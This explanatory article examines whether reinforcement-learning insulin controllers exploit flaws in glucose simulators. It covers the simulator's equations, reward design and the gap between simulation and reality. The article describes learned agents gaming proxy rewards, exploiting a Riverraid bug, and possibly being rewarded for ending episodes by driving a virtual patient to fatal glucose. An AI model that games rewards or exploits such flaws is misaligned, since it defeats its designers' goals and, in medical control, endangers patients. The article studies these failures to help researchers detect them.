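# Do reinforcement-learning insulin controllers exploit flaws in glucose simulators?

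## Insulin control, the virtual patient and the learning agent

A reinforcement-learning insulin controller is a program that learns by trial and error how much insulin to give a person with type 1 diabetes. Researchers do almost all of this training on virtual patients, sets of equations that imitate how a body handles food and insulin. Most use the UVA/Padova simulator, built at the Universities of Virginia and Padova, or simglucose, an open-source Python program based on it. Both simplify reality, so controllers could learn doses that work only because of what the simulators leave out or get wrong, such as exercise, irregular meals and realistic sensor errors.

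No published study appears to have traced a learned dosing habit to a specific flaw in a glucose simulator, so the evidence is indirect and varies in strength. If a simulator omits part of human physiology, a controller could learn something false. An experiment can provide stronger evidence by showing that the controller's results depend on that omission. Neither finding establishes harm to patients, which would require separate evidence.

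### Type 1 diabetes and the timing problem

Insulin is the hormone that lowers blood glucose. It makes tissues take up glucose and reduces the amount the liver releases. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells in the pancreas that make insulin, and the person has to take insulin for life. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* gives an estimate of 9.5 million cases worldwide in 2025.

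Treatment has two parts. Basal insulin is a steady background supply that balances the liver's glucose output overnight and between meals. A bolus is a larger dose taken for a meal or to bring down a high reading. The usual aim is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and the share of time spent in this range, called time in range, is a standard measure of success.

Glucose above the range damages the eyes, kidneys, heart and limbs over years. Hypoglycemia (glucose below the range) is the acute danger. The brain runs mainly on glucose and cannot store more than a few minutes' supply, as Visentin (2016) explains in *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments*, a doctoral thesis from Padova. An insulin overdose can cause coma or death. Time in range does not capture this difference in danger, because a minute at 45 mg/dL lowers it as much as a minute at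 185 mg/dL.

Delays make insulin dosing hard. A pump delivers insulin under the skin. The insulin takes time to reach the blood and longer to act, and the pump cannot remove it once delivered. Glucose readings are also delayed, because a continuous glucose monitor (CGM) takes a measurement about every five minutes in the fluid between cells, where glucose changes later than in the blood.

*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) reports a simulation in which a pump jammed at its maximum rate of 150 units an hour in virtual patients whose glucose was steady at 110 mg/dL. Even in a patient very sensitive to insulin, glucose took 27.5 minutes to fall to 90 mg/dL and 37.5 minutes to reach 70. By then the pump had delivered about 94 units, roughly what the average adult in the simulator needs in two days, so a controller that waits for glucose to fall before it stops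 dosing would stop too late.

### The closed loop and its two standard controllers

A closed-loop system, or artificial pancreas, combines a CGM, a pump and a controller, the program that turns readings into doses. According to *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*, commercial systems commonly adjust delivery every five minutes and forecast glucose 30 to 60 minutes ahead. All but one still need the user to enter the carbohydrates in each meal, and the exception needs a rough description of the meal. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviews 69 studies of algorithms for unannounced meals, which the user doesn't report to the system.

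Studies of learned controllers usually measure them against one or both of two older methods.

Basal-bolus dosing uses the same arithmetic that patients use. The basal rate is fixed. For a meal, the controller divides the grams of carbohydrate by the patient's carbohydrate ratio, the number of grams that one unit of insulin covers. If glucose is already high, it adds a correction equal to the excess over the target divided by the correction factor, which is the fall in glucose expected from one unit. A common rule of thumb estimates that factor as 1,700 divided by the total daily insulin, so someone who uses 34 units a day has a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit. If that person has a carbohydrate ratio of 15 grams per unit and a target of 120 mg/dL, a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate at a glucose of 220 mg/dL requires 4 units for the food and 2 for the correction.

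Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control needs no meal information. It works from the error, meaning the gap between the glucose reading and the target, and adds up three terms:

dose rate = *K*ₚ × (present error) + *K*ᵢ × (error accumulated over time) + *K*d × (rate of change of the error)

The three constants set how strongly each term counts, and an engineer tunes them for each patient. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) write that PID was the most common basis for commercial products at the time and that its main weakness was slowness. PID responds to a meal only once glucose has begun to rise, so the insulin arrives late and may still be acting after the meal has passed. Kovatchev and colleagues showed a simulated PID controller causing hypoglycemia a few hours after eating, which clinicians had also reported in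 people. Kovatchev and colleagues acknowledged that different tuning might have done better.

A basal-bolus controller receives the size of the meal, but plain PID and the learned controller in Fox and colleagues' main set-up do not. This difference matters for any claim that a learned controller beat basal-bolus or PID.

### Inside the UVA/Padova simulator

The simulator consists of a virtual patient, a sensor, a pump and whichever controller the researcher wants to test. The patient is a compartment model, which treats the body as a few connected pools and uses differential equations to calculate how fast glucose or insulin flows between them. In the 2008 version, thirteen numbers describe the patient's state at any moment.

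| Part of the model | What the state variables track | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Stomach and gut | Solid food in the stomach, liquid food in the stomach, glucose in the gut | 3 |
| Glucose | Glucose in plasma and fast-exchanging tissue, glucose in slow-exchanging tissue | 2 |
| Insulin under the skin | Insulin as it arrives, insulin broken down into single molecules | 2 |
| Insulin in the body | Insulin in the liver, insulin in plasma | 2 |
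| Delayed insulin action | One delay for uptake by tissue, two in a row for the liver | 3 |
| Sensor site | Glucose in the fluid under the skin | 1 |

A meal enters the stomach as solid food, turns to liquid and passes into the gut. The stomach empties fastest when it is full or nearly empty and more slowly in between. From the gut, glucose passes into the plasma, where the main balance of the model is struck:

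change in plasma glucose = meal glucose + liver output − use by the brain and red blood cells − loss in urine − flow into slow tissue + flow back from it

The brain and red blood cells use a constant amount of glucose. The kidneys remove glucose only when its plasma level is above a threshold. The liver releases less glucose as plasma glucose rises, and less still as the delayed insulin signal builds up. Uptake in the slow-exchanging tissue, which mostly represents muscle and fat, depends on both glucose and insulin action and levels off as glucose rises.

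An insulin dose passes through the two pools under the skin into the plasma, moves back and forth between plasma and liver, and affects glucose only through the three delay variables. The last equation makes glucose at the sensor site move towards plasma glucose at a fixed rate, so it lags behind every rise and fall. A separate sensor model then adds calibration error and random noise, and the controller receives only the resulting reading.

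All the virtual patients share one set of equations but differ in their parameters, such as how strongly insulin suppresses the liver's glucose output. The full 2008 simulator has 300 patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. The parameters rest on unusually rich data from 204 healthy people, who ate a meal while researchers used labelled glucose to measure separately how much glucose came from the food, how much came from the liver and how much the tissues removed. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) report in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* that the developers had no comparable data for type 1 diabetes, so they kept the variation between healthy people and shifted some of the averages.

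The 2013 version added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, and a stronger effect of insulin when glucose is low. *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues, 2018) describes the 2017 version. That version varies insulin sensitivity over the day, includes the early-morning rise in glucose known as the dawn phenomenon, and has newer models of sensor error and fast-acting insulin. Its developers say these changes extend the simulator's valid use from a single meal to a single day.

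### What the FDA accepted

In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in the preclinical testing of certain insulin treatments, including closed-loop control. That April, it allowed a closed-loop trial in people based on simulations alone. The University of Virginia said this cut development time from several years to six months.

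The simulator thus replaced the animal experiments that would have preceded the human trial, but not the trial itself. Kovatchev and colleagues, who built it, called simulation "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials", and thought it premature to say that the simulator had an FDA approval label. Machine-learning papers often describe it as approved anyway; Fox and colleagues, for example, write of an "FDA-approved glucose simulator".

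Dalla Man and colleagues state that the FDA accepted both the 2008 and the 2013 versions for a single-meal scenario only. They warn that simulating several meals in a row would give unrealistic results, because the virtual patient's parameters never change with time. Learned controllers typically train on whole days with several meals, which on the 2008 model is outside the conditions the FDA accepted.

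### simglucose

Much of the reinforcement-learning work uses *Simglucose*, which Xie released in 2018 for research purposes only. It re-creates the 2008 model in Python with 30 virtual patients, ten from each age group. Much of its appeal is convenience. It follows the standard programming interface for reinforcement learning, so a researcher can connect an existing learning algorithm with a few lines of code. It also comes with a random meal generator, a default reward and ready-made basal-bolus and PID controllers. *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* points out that the universities' own version confines an algorithm to a block inside Matlab Simulink, a commercial modelling package. Simglucose's code has faults separate from those of the 2008 equations, and the FDA's decision about the universities' software does not extend to it.

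### Five minutes of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy, the rule that turns observations into doses, to collect as much reward as possible over time. Fox and colleagues' controller, for example, works in five-minute steps.

The controller begins the step by observing the last four hours of CGM readings and insulin doses, 48 of each. It can't see the 13 state variables or the meals, and has to infer the meals from changes in glucose. Suppose the latest reading is 165 mg/dL and glucose is rising.

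The policy, a neural network, turns this history into a dose. During training it sets a range of doses and picks one at random, so that it keeps trying alternatives. The largest dose it can give in one step is about equal to the patient's normal meal bolus. The researchers mapped half of the network's output range to zero insulin to encourage sparing use.

The simulator then applies the dose and any scheduled food, moves the virtual patient forward by five minutes, and produces a new reading, say 171. A formula converts glucose into a reward. Fox and colleagues use the negative of the Magni risk, a score of how dangerous a glucose value is. The risk rises faster as glucose gets too low than as it gets too high.

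Finally, the algorithm updates the policy using a second network, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given dose in a given situation. The algorithm compares that estimate with the reward received plus the network's estimate for the next situation, and adjusts the network to narrow the gap. It then shifts the policy towards doses with higher estimates.

The dose has almost no effect on the reward for this one step, because the insulin has barely left the skin. It affects the rewards over the following hours, and the estimates have to link those rewards back to the dose. Fox and colleagues multiply future rewards by 0.99 for each step of delay, so a reward four hours away still counts for about 62 percent of an immediate one. The policy therefore learns the consequences of a dose entirely from how the simulator models those hours.

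### Why patients cannot take the simulator's place

An untrained policy doses more or less at random and improves partly by learning which doses have bad results. In a person, some of those doses would cause severe hypoglycemia. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) explains that it stays in simulation because insulin dosing is too safety-critical for experiments on real patients.

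Even without the danger, the amount of experience needed would be an obstacle. Fox and colleagues report results on more than 2.1 million hours of simulated data, or about 240 years. Simulating that much is manageable because the universities' simulator runs a day of closed-loop control in under two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*.

Engineers also test PID controllers on virtual patients, but a PID controller has a fixed form and three constants to tune. A neural network can fit its doses much more closely to the behaviour of the simulator's equations, including behaviour that no real body shares. Exercise is the clearest example. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* notes that the UVA/Padova simulator does not model the effects of physical activity on glucose. However long a policy trains on it, the training never includes a day when a long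 walk makes an ordinary lunch dose too large.

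## How exploiting a simulator differs from exploiting a reward

A learned controller can score well in training and still dose badly because the reward measures the wrong thing, or because the virtual patient responds to insulin in a way that no real patient does. Correcting one fault does not correct the other, so a researcher with a bad policy needs to know which fault produced it.

### Policy, dynamics and reward

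Reinforcement learning ranks policies by their return, which is the total reward that a policy collects on average, with later rewards counting for less:

*J*(π; *P*, *R*) = average over many runs of (*R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ + …)

Here π is the policy, *R* is the reward at each step and γ is the discount, which Fox and colleagues set to 0.99. *P* is the dynamics, the rules that determine the next glucose value from the current state and the dose. Papers usually omit *P*, as *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) does, because they work with only one set of dynamics. Insulin control involves at least two, the simulator's and the patient's.

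Reward exploitation can happen with the dynamics held fixed. Designers write down a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward, the thing they actually want. Compared with some baseline policy π₀, the trained policy π does better on the proxy and worse on the truth:

*J*(π; simulator, proxy) > *J*(π₀; simulator, proxy)
*J*(π; simulator, true) < *J*(π₀; simulator, true)

A researcher who can write down the true reward can compute all four numbers on a laptop. No patient is necessary.

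Simulator exploitation can happen with the reward held fixed. In its clearest form, the policy gains under the simulator's dynamics and loses under real ones:

*J*(π; simulator, *R*) > *J*(π₀; simulator, *R*)
*J*(π; real, *R*) < *J*(π₀; real, *R*)

A simulator shows only how well a controller performs in simulation. If a dose works there because the program omits exercise, the simulated glucose trace looks like good control. Finding out whether the controller would do worse in reality requires outside evidence, such as a better simulator, recorded data or a trial in people. Even then, a loss in reality could have many causes, so calling it simulator exploitation requires tying the simulated gain to a particular flaw in the simulator.

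### Insulin cost against health risk

The published cases of "reward hacking" in glucose control all involve flaws in the reward, not the simulator. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulated tasks: traffic, a COVID-19 response, an Atari game and Fox and colleagues' glucose environment. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy and scored them on a separate true reward.

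In the glucose task, the proxy was a measure of glycemic risk and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit for hypoglycemia at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. Larger networks reduced the risk of hypoglycemia more than smaller ones, but they gave more insulin and their treatment cost more overall. True reward fell in five of the nine cases in the study. The behaviour changed abruptly at some network size in four of those five, but not in the glucose task.

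At those prices, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, or twelve weeks' supply for someone who uses 50 units a day. The larger networks therefore used more than that amount of insulin for each visit they prevented. Whether this counts as a failure depends on who is paying. Pan and colleagues took the position of a patient who would choose the cheapest treatment over the safest, but a clinician could reasonably prefer the larger network. Fox and colleagues had already warned that their reward might lead to excess insulin use because it doesn't include the cost of insulin.

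Laidlaw and colleagues used the same environment with the roles reversed. Their proxy reward favours lower insulin costs, and their true reward measures health risk. Their stricter definition of reward hacking requires that the proxy correlate with the true reward in the situations a base policy encounters, and that the trained policy end up with a lower true return than the base policy. For glucose, the base policy was a network trained to imitate a tuned PID controller.

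| Policy | True return, in thousands (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |
| Trained on the proxy, with the best penalty for departing from the base policy | −47.6 |
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy, with the better of two penalties on changes in doses | −73.4 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −599.0 |

These are medians of five training runs. Training on the proxy alone made the true return about eight times worse than the base policy's. The penalty in the fourth row, which kept the doses in each situation similar to the base policy's, did not help, because giving only slightly less insulin at each step can still let glucose drift far outside the healthy range. The successful penalty compared how often the trained and base policies reached each combination of state and dose. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by its true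 return, which a designer without the true reward could not do.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, kept this reversed arrangement, with financial cost as the proxy and health risk as the truth. Their method collects preferences between runs of the trained policy and runs of a reference policy, then uses them to learn a correction to add to the proxy. The preferences came from a formula based on the true reward, with some randomness, rather than from clinicians. In the glucose task, policies trained on the repaired reward beat the reference policy and, in at least one round, significantly beat every rival method across nine repeats. Much longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse again, so the repair had not removed every fault.

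The three studies establish that reward exploitation occurs in glucose simulation, and Laidlaw and colleagues' results show that it can be severe. None of the studies provides evidence about simulator exploitation, because each computes both the proxy and the true reward from the same virtual patient. Any error in how that patient responds to insulin affects both scores, so comparing them can't expose it. Cost and health also swap roles between the studies, which shows that researchers choose what counts as the "true reward", whereas a patient's actual response to a dose doesn't depend on such a choice.

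### An aircraft that stopped moving

Pan and colleagues did observe agents exploiting a simulator, but in the Atari game *Riverraid*, where the player flies a plane along a river and scores points by destroying enemies. The true reward was the game score, while the proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive and shooting as little as possible. The proxy mostly worked, since larger networks flew better, survived longer, and earned points by passing checkpoints.

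Some agents found another way to collect the proxy reward, using a bug that could halt the plane at the start of the level while the simulation carried on. The stationary plane met no enemies, so the agent survived without firing. This is simulator exploitation because fixing the bug would remove the gain even if the reward stayed the same.

Anyone watching *Riverraid* can see that the plane is stationary. A comparable fault in a glucose simulator could be much harder to notice. If simulated glucose recovered too readily after an insulin overdose, for example, the trace would stay in range and the policy would look skilful. *Riverraid* shows that learning agents find and use simulator faults that increase their reward, but it can't show that a glucose simulator has such a fault.

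### The Magni risk

Some glucose rewards are harder to classify, and checking them requires the actual numbers. Fox and colleagues' reward is the negative of the Magni risk, which they say equals 25 at both 70 and 280 mg/dL. The formula printed in their paper is

risk(*b*) = 10 × (3.35506 × (log *b*)^0.8353 − 3.7932)²

where *b* is glucose in mg/dL. With natural logarithms this gives about 553 at 70 and 1,087 at 280, and its minimum lies near 3 mg/dL, a fatal level. Logarithms to base 10 do not rescue it. They give about 33 and 108, with the minimum near 14 mg/dL. A slightly different constant and a different placing of the brackets do reproduce the stated values:

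risk(*b*) = 10 × [3.5506 × ((ln *b*)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²

This version gives a risk of 25 at both points and has its minimum at about 139 mg/dL. It assigns a risk of 69 to a glucose of 45 mg/dL and 4 to a glucose of 185 mg/dL, while time in range counts both readings equally as out of range.

The misprint in the risk formula probably didn't affect the experiments. Fox and colleagues report median risks between about 3.6 and 8.9, and the printed formula can't produce values that low at any healthy glucose level. But anyone who copied the printed formula into new code would reward a controller for lethal doses. That would be a fault in the reward, which plotting risk against glucose would reveal.

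### When ending the episode pays

Even the correct formula can favor ending the simulation early. Risk is never negative, so the reward is never positive, and the policy incurs a penalty at almost every step while the virtual patient is alive. The penalties stop when the simulation ends, which happens if glucose falls below 10 mg/dL or rises above 1,000. Fox and colleagues recognized that a policy could maximize this reward by reaching a fatal glucose level as fast as possible.

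The strength of the incentive depends on the discount factor. Suppose a policy keeps a patient at an average risk of 8, close to what PID achieved in their tests. Ten days contain 2,880 five-minute steps, so the undiscounted penalty for surviving them is 2,880 × 8 = 23,040. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty is only about 8 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 800, because steps after the second day add almost nothing to the total.

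The policy has to compare this with the cost of dying. The risk at a glucose of 40 mg/dL, the lowest reading that the sensor can give, is about 84. If the patient spends the final descent at an average risk of 80, death is cheaper than survival under these assumptions:

- Without discounting, death pays if the descent takes less than 288 steps, which is a whole day.
- With a discount of 0.99, death pays only if the descent takes less than about 52 minutes.

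If the reward used actual glucose instead of the sensor reading, the descent would incur a larger penalty, because the risk reaches about 400 at 10 mg/dL. A policy that already controls glucose well therefore has little or nothing to gain from killing the patient. The incentive is much stronger early in training. If an unskilled policy leaves glucose at 400 mg/dL, where the risk is about 56, the discounted penalty for survival totals about 5,600, and the policy would gain from a descent lasting up to ten hours.

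Fox and colleagues added a penalty of 100,000 for any run that ended this way. That is 125 times the discounted penalty for surviving in the example, so dying no longer scores better than surviving. In a comparison on six virtual patients, the added penalty reduced the share of ten-day runs with catastrophic failure (glucose below 5 mg/dL) from 4.2 percent to 0.2 percent.

The agents without the penalty may have learned to end their episodes, but the result also fits a simpler explanation. A large penalty discourages every route to a fatal glucose low, including overdoses that resulted from poor control and gained the policy nothing. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by checking whether failures became rarer as heavier discounting reduced the reward lost by surviving, or whether the failing policies gave large doses when glucose was already low, but Fox and colleagues report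 neither check.

When they adapted a trained policy to a new patient, they dropped the penalty and instead added 100 to every reward. This makes the reward positive whenever glucose is between about 36 and 573 mg/dL, so keeping the simulated patient alive longer within that range increases the total reward. Adding a constant to every reward would not change which policy is best if episodes had a fixed length, but it can here because the policy can influence how long an episode lasts.

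The same issue can arise even if the run doesn't stop early. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' set-up, a virtual patient who dies enters a state in which every reward is zero until the scheduled end of the run. If rewards are negative while the patient is alive and death carries no separate penalty, zero is the highest reward available.

This case is mostly reward exploitation. A real patient's glucose record would also end at death, so the flaw is that the reward function assigns death a value of zero. But the deaths also depend partly on the simulator. Fox and colleagues note that their virtual patients never eat in response to low glucose, whereas people commonly do. A snack would interrupt many of the falls in glucose that end these episodes.

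### The default reward in simglucose

The documented default reward in simglucose has a different weakness. At each step it pays the previous risk minus the present one, so the policy gains when risk falls and loses when risk rises. This looks sensible for a single step. Added up without discounting, however, nearly everything cancels:

(risk₀ − risk₁) + (risk₁ − risk₂) + … + (risk_{T−1} − risk_T) = risk₀ − risk_T

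The total reward depends only on the first and last values. A virtual patient who spends the night at 45 mg/dL and returns to 139 by the end of the run earns the same total as one who stays at 139 throughout, because the reward lost as glucose falls is regained as it rises.

Discounting changes this. With a discount γ the total becomes

risk₀ − (1 − γ) × (risk₁ + γ risk₂ + … + γ^{T−2} risk_{T−1}) − γ^{T−1} risk_T

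At γ = 0.99 each intermediate risk does count, but at only a hundredth of its usual weight. In a very long run the last term vanishes, and the formula ranks policies exactly as the discounted negative risk does. The default reward is therefore sound for a learner that discounts over a long horizon, but badly misleading for training on short runs or for comparing controllers by their summed raw rewards. It avoids the early-death problem because an episode that stops at a fatal glucose level ends with a very high risk, and the policy never recovers that loss.

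A policy that allowed overnight glucose lows because they did not reduce its total reward would be exploiting the reward. It would do so even if the virtual patient were a perfect copy of a real one, and anyone who looked at the simulated glucose trace could see the lows.

### Why the best simulated policy looks better than it is

Simulator exploitation in glucose control has not been demonstrated as directly as reward exploitation, but the mismatch between simulation and reality is a general reason to expect simulated scores to be too high. Roboticists met this problem earlier because they also train policies in simulation and then transfer them to a machine. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) reviews the work on this mismatch, which roboticists call the reality gap.

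Part of the gap between simulated and real performance comes from selecting the policy with the highest simulated score. Suppose 100 policies would each keep a real patient's glucose in range 70 percent of the time, and the simulator misjudges each one by a random error with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The highest simulated score will be about 77.5 percent on average, mainly because that policy's error happened to be favourable. In a real patient, the policy would still achieve 70 percent.

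*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this effect the simulation optimization bias. The paper considers a simulator whose physical parameters are uncertain, so that training uses a limited sample of possible parameter values. If *Ĵ*(π) is the score of a policy on that sample, then

average of [max over π of *Ĵ*(π)] ≥ max over π of [average of *Ĵ*(π)]

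The left side is the score a researcher expects to see after picking the best policy for each sample. The right side is the best score any single policy could achieve across all possible parameter values. The inequality follows from Jensen's inequality, and it means that optimizing in simulation systematically overestimates performance in the target world. A wider search gives more chances to find a favourable error. With 1,000 policies in the example above, the winning policy would appear to reach almost 80 percent. Training a neural network by reinforcement learning searches a far larger space, but the errors of similar policies are not independent, so the example can't be scaled up directly.

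This result has limited implications for insulin, for two reasons. First, a policy with an inflated score can still be a real improvement. One that scores 80 percent in simulation and 74 percent in patients still beats a baseline of 70 percent. Second, the theorem deals only with uncertain parameters, such as a patient's insulin sensitivity, and treats the real patient as one more draw from the range that the simulator covers. If the simulator's equations leave out exercise, no choice of parameters can account for it, and the omission adds to the error that the theorem describes.

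*Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) describes two ways to narrow the gap between simulation and reality. One fits the simulator's parameters to measurements of the real system. The other, domain randomization, varies the parameters during training so that the policy can't rely on any single set of values. The paper's own method also adjusts that variation based on how policies perform on the real robot. Its experiments used 700 real-world runs in total, and each such run for an insulin controller would need a patient.

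The robotics work gives reason to distrust the size of a simulated gain, but it does not identify any behaviour that produced the gain.

### The artifact-removal test

To show that a policy depends on a particular artifact, a researcher can remove the artifact and see what happens to the policy's advantage over a baseline. Let *A* be that advantage:

*A*(dynamics) = *J*(π; dynamics, *R*) − *J*(π₀; dynamics, *R*)

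The researcher computes *A* in both the original simulator and a corrected version. The reward, virtual patients, meals and random sensor errors stay the same, and neither policy trains further. If the artifact is the absence of exercise, the corrected version adds exercise.

The baseline is essential because correcting the simulator often makes the task harder for every controller. If patients spend less time in range under a learned policy once exercise is added, the reason may just be that their glucose is harder to control. The invented figures below give the percentage of time in range under a learned policy and under PID.

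| Simulator | Learned policy | PID | Advantage | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no exercise | 80 | 72 | +8 | |
| Exercise added, case A | 70 | 62 | +8 | No sign of dependence |
| Exercise added, case B | 63 | 62 | +1 | Most of the advantage depended on the artifact |
| Exercise added, case C | 57 | 62 | −5 | The learned policy is now the worse choice |

The learned policy's score falls in all three cases, but only B and C suggest that its advantage relied on patients who never exercise.

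Even a clear result can mislead, because the baseline may have adapted to the artifact too. Fox and colleagues tuned their PID controller separately for each virtual patient by repeated search, so it may also have fit the simulator, and comparing the learned policy with it could understate the policy's dependence on the artifact. The altered simulator must also be closer to reality than the original. Adding exercise meets this requirement, but switching off sensor noise would make the test less like using a real device, and a lost advantage there would be weak evidence about patients.

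If a policy loses its advantage in the corrected simulator, that also doesn't show how it gained the advantage. The policy might have actively used the lack of exercise in the original simulator, for instance by giving larger lunch doses than would be safe before a walk. Or it might respond badly to exercise only because it never encountered any in training. The policy depends on the flaw in both cases, but only active use fits the definition of simulator exploitation. To tell the two apart, the researcher would need to identify the dosing pattern that earned the extra reward, then retrain the policy in the corrected simulator and check whether the pattern disappears.

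### Overfitting and useful adaptation

Ordinary overfitting can look like simulator exploitation. An overfitted policy suits the particular meals and sensor errors of its training runs and does worse on new runs from the same simulator. Testing with new random meals and sensor errors can therefore reveal overfitting, but not simulator exploitation, because every new run contains the same simulator flaw.

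Fox and colleagues' results show how large such errors can be within a single simulator. When they kept the policy from the end of training, 44.56 percent of the ten-day test runs ended in catastrophic failure. When they kept the version with the lowest risk over ten days of validation data, 19.39 percent still did. The rate fell to 0.07 percent only when they first discarded every version that had let glucose drop below 30 mg/dL during validation. The virtual patients were the same in all three cases. The dangerous policies had looked good on a small sample of simulated days, and simulating more days was enough to expose them.

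The other explanation is that the policy has learned something true. Insulin acts slowly in both the simulator and people, so a policy that holds back because earlier doses are still working is responding to a real delay. Removing that delay from the simulator would erase the benefit, but that wouldn't show that the policy had exploited a flaw.

Whether a learned habit exploits the simulator can depend on how closely the simulated meals match those of the people who will use the controller. Suppose a policy learns to give insulin shortly before seven each morning because breakfast always follows in the simulator. This is good anticipation for someone with fixed mealtimes and could reduce their morning rise in glucose, but the same dose could cause hypoglycemia in someone who sometimes skips breakfast.

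## Evidence from the equations: physiology the virtual patient leaves out

In the 2008 and 2013 versions of the UVA/Padova simulator, an insulin dose has the same effect at any hour of any day if the patient's bodily state is the same. The only outside inputs that change glucose are carbohydrate and hormone doses. In real people, exercise, illness, fatty meals and blocked infusion sets also affect glucose.

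The table shows what each version can represent. "Not listed" means that Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues do not include the feature among the upgrades they describe for the 2017 version.

| Physiology or fault | 2008 | 2013 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | No | No | Not listed |
| Insulin sensitivity that varies over the day | No | No | Added |
| Dawn rise in glucose | No | No | Added |
| Release of glucagon against low glucose | No | Added | Yes |
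| Stronger insulin action at low glucose | No | Added | Yes |
| Illness, stress, menstrual cycle | No | No | Not listed |
| Fat and protein in meals | No | No | Not listed |
| Blocked or leaking infusion set | No | No | Not listed |

Simglucose, like the 2008 version, has none of these features unless a researcher adds them.

### How the model turns insulin into a fall in glucose

Two equations do most of the work. In the 2008 version, the rate at which muscle and fat take up glucose is

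*U* = (*V*₀ + *V*ₓ*X*) × *G*ₜ ÷ (*K* + *G*ₜ)

*G*ₜ is the glucose in the slow-exchanging tissue, and *X* is the delayed action of insulin, which follows how far plasma insulin is above its basal level. *V*₀ sets the uptake at basal insulin, *V*ₓ sets the extra uptake per unit of insulin action, and *K* is the amount of glucose at which uptake is half its maximum.

The liver's glucose output is

*L* = *k*₁ − *k*₂*G*ₚ − *k*₃*X*ₗ

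Here *G*ₚ is plasma glucose and *X*ₗ is a delayed signal that follows total plasma insulin, including the basal part. The constant *k*₁ is the output at zero glucose and zero insulin. The other two constants set how strongly glucose and insulin suppress that output.

*V*ₓ and *k*₃ together determine a patient's insulin sensitivity, and Visentin considers them the most important of the model's 26 free parameters. In the 2008 and 2013 versions, both stay constant within each virtual patient.

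This constant sensitivity changes which dose earns the most reward. The Magni risk penalizes lows more steeply than highs, so if sensitivity varied unpredictably, the best dose would be smaller to allow for days when insulin acts more strongly than usual. With *V*ₓ and *k*₃ fixed, a policy loses reward by making that allowance. Training on many virtual patients at once exposes a policy to different sensitivities, but the policy could still learn to recognize each patient's fixed response from recent doses and readings.

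### Exercise

Working muscle takes up more glucose for three reasons, according to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*. Greater blood flow carries more insulin to the muscle, the insulin receptors become more sensitive, and contraction activates the transporters that bring glucose into the cell. In the uptake equation, the first two effects would appear as a larger *V*ₓ. The effect of contraction does not depend on insulin, so it would need a larger *V*₀ or a new term.

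Schiavon notes in a thesis from Padova that exercise raises both glucose uptake by the tissues and the liver's glucose output. Most of the studies behind that finding tested people who had not recently eaten, although many people exercise a few hours after a meal. Walking, running and cycling usually lower glucose, while sprinting and weightlifting can raise it.

In *Physical activity into the meal glucose-insulin model of type 1 diabetes* (2009), Dalla Man and Cobelli, two of the simulator's developers, added three candidate exercise models to the equations and simulated 15 and 30 minutes of mild to moderate activity. They chose one as the most reliable but said it still needed validation against data. The 2013 version of the simulator did not include it.

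The metamodel study fitted its own equations to data from one patient, a 50-year-old man who was training for a triathlon. One unit of insulin lowered his glucose by about 26 mg/dL, and each extra heartbeat per minute lowered it by 0.03 mg/dL every minute. If his heart beat 60 times a minute faster than at rest for half an hour, his glucose would fall by 54 mg/dL, about as much as with 2 units of insulin. A fit to one athletic man is weak evidence about other people, but an unmodelled effect equal to 2 units is as large as many correction doses.

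A simulator without exercise therefore does not train a policy to hold back part of a dose, or to distinguish a fall caused by exercise from one caused by insulin. Even if a researcher added exercise, a controller that observes only glucose and past doses could not detect it until glucose began to fall. In the metamodel study's simulations, a controller without heart-rate data sometimes took 20 minutes longer to respond effectively.

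### The same correction dose at rest and during exercise

The average adult in the 2013 simulator weighs 69.7 kg and uses about 42.5 units of insulin a day (0.61 units per kilogram). By the 1,700 rule, which Dalla Man and colleagues adopted for this version, one unit lowers that person's glucose by 1,700 ÷ 42.5 = 40 mg/dL. The correction dose for a reading of 220 mg/dL and a target of 120 is therefore 2.5 units. Glucose then settles at 120 if the rule is right for this patient and no food or earlier bolus is still acting.

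*Model-Free Machine Learning in Biomedicine*, a reinforcement-learning study, added exercise to its simulations by hand, on three evenings a week from 18:00 to 20:00. Insulin sensitivity rose by up to 33 percent within half an hour of the start of exercise and returned to normal over the four hours after it ended.

If sensitivity is 33 percent higher, the same 2.5 units lower glucose by 133 mg/dL instead of 100, to 87. The correction alone is still safe. A correction calculated the same way would take this patient below 70 only if glucose started above about 270.

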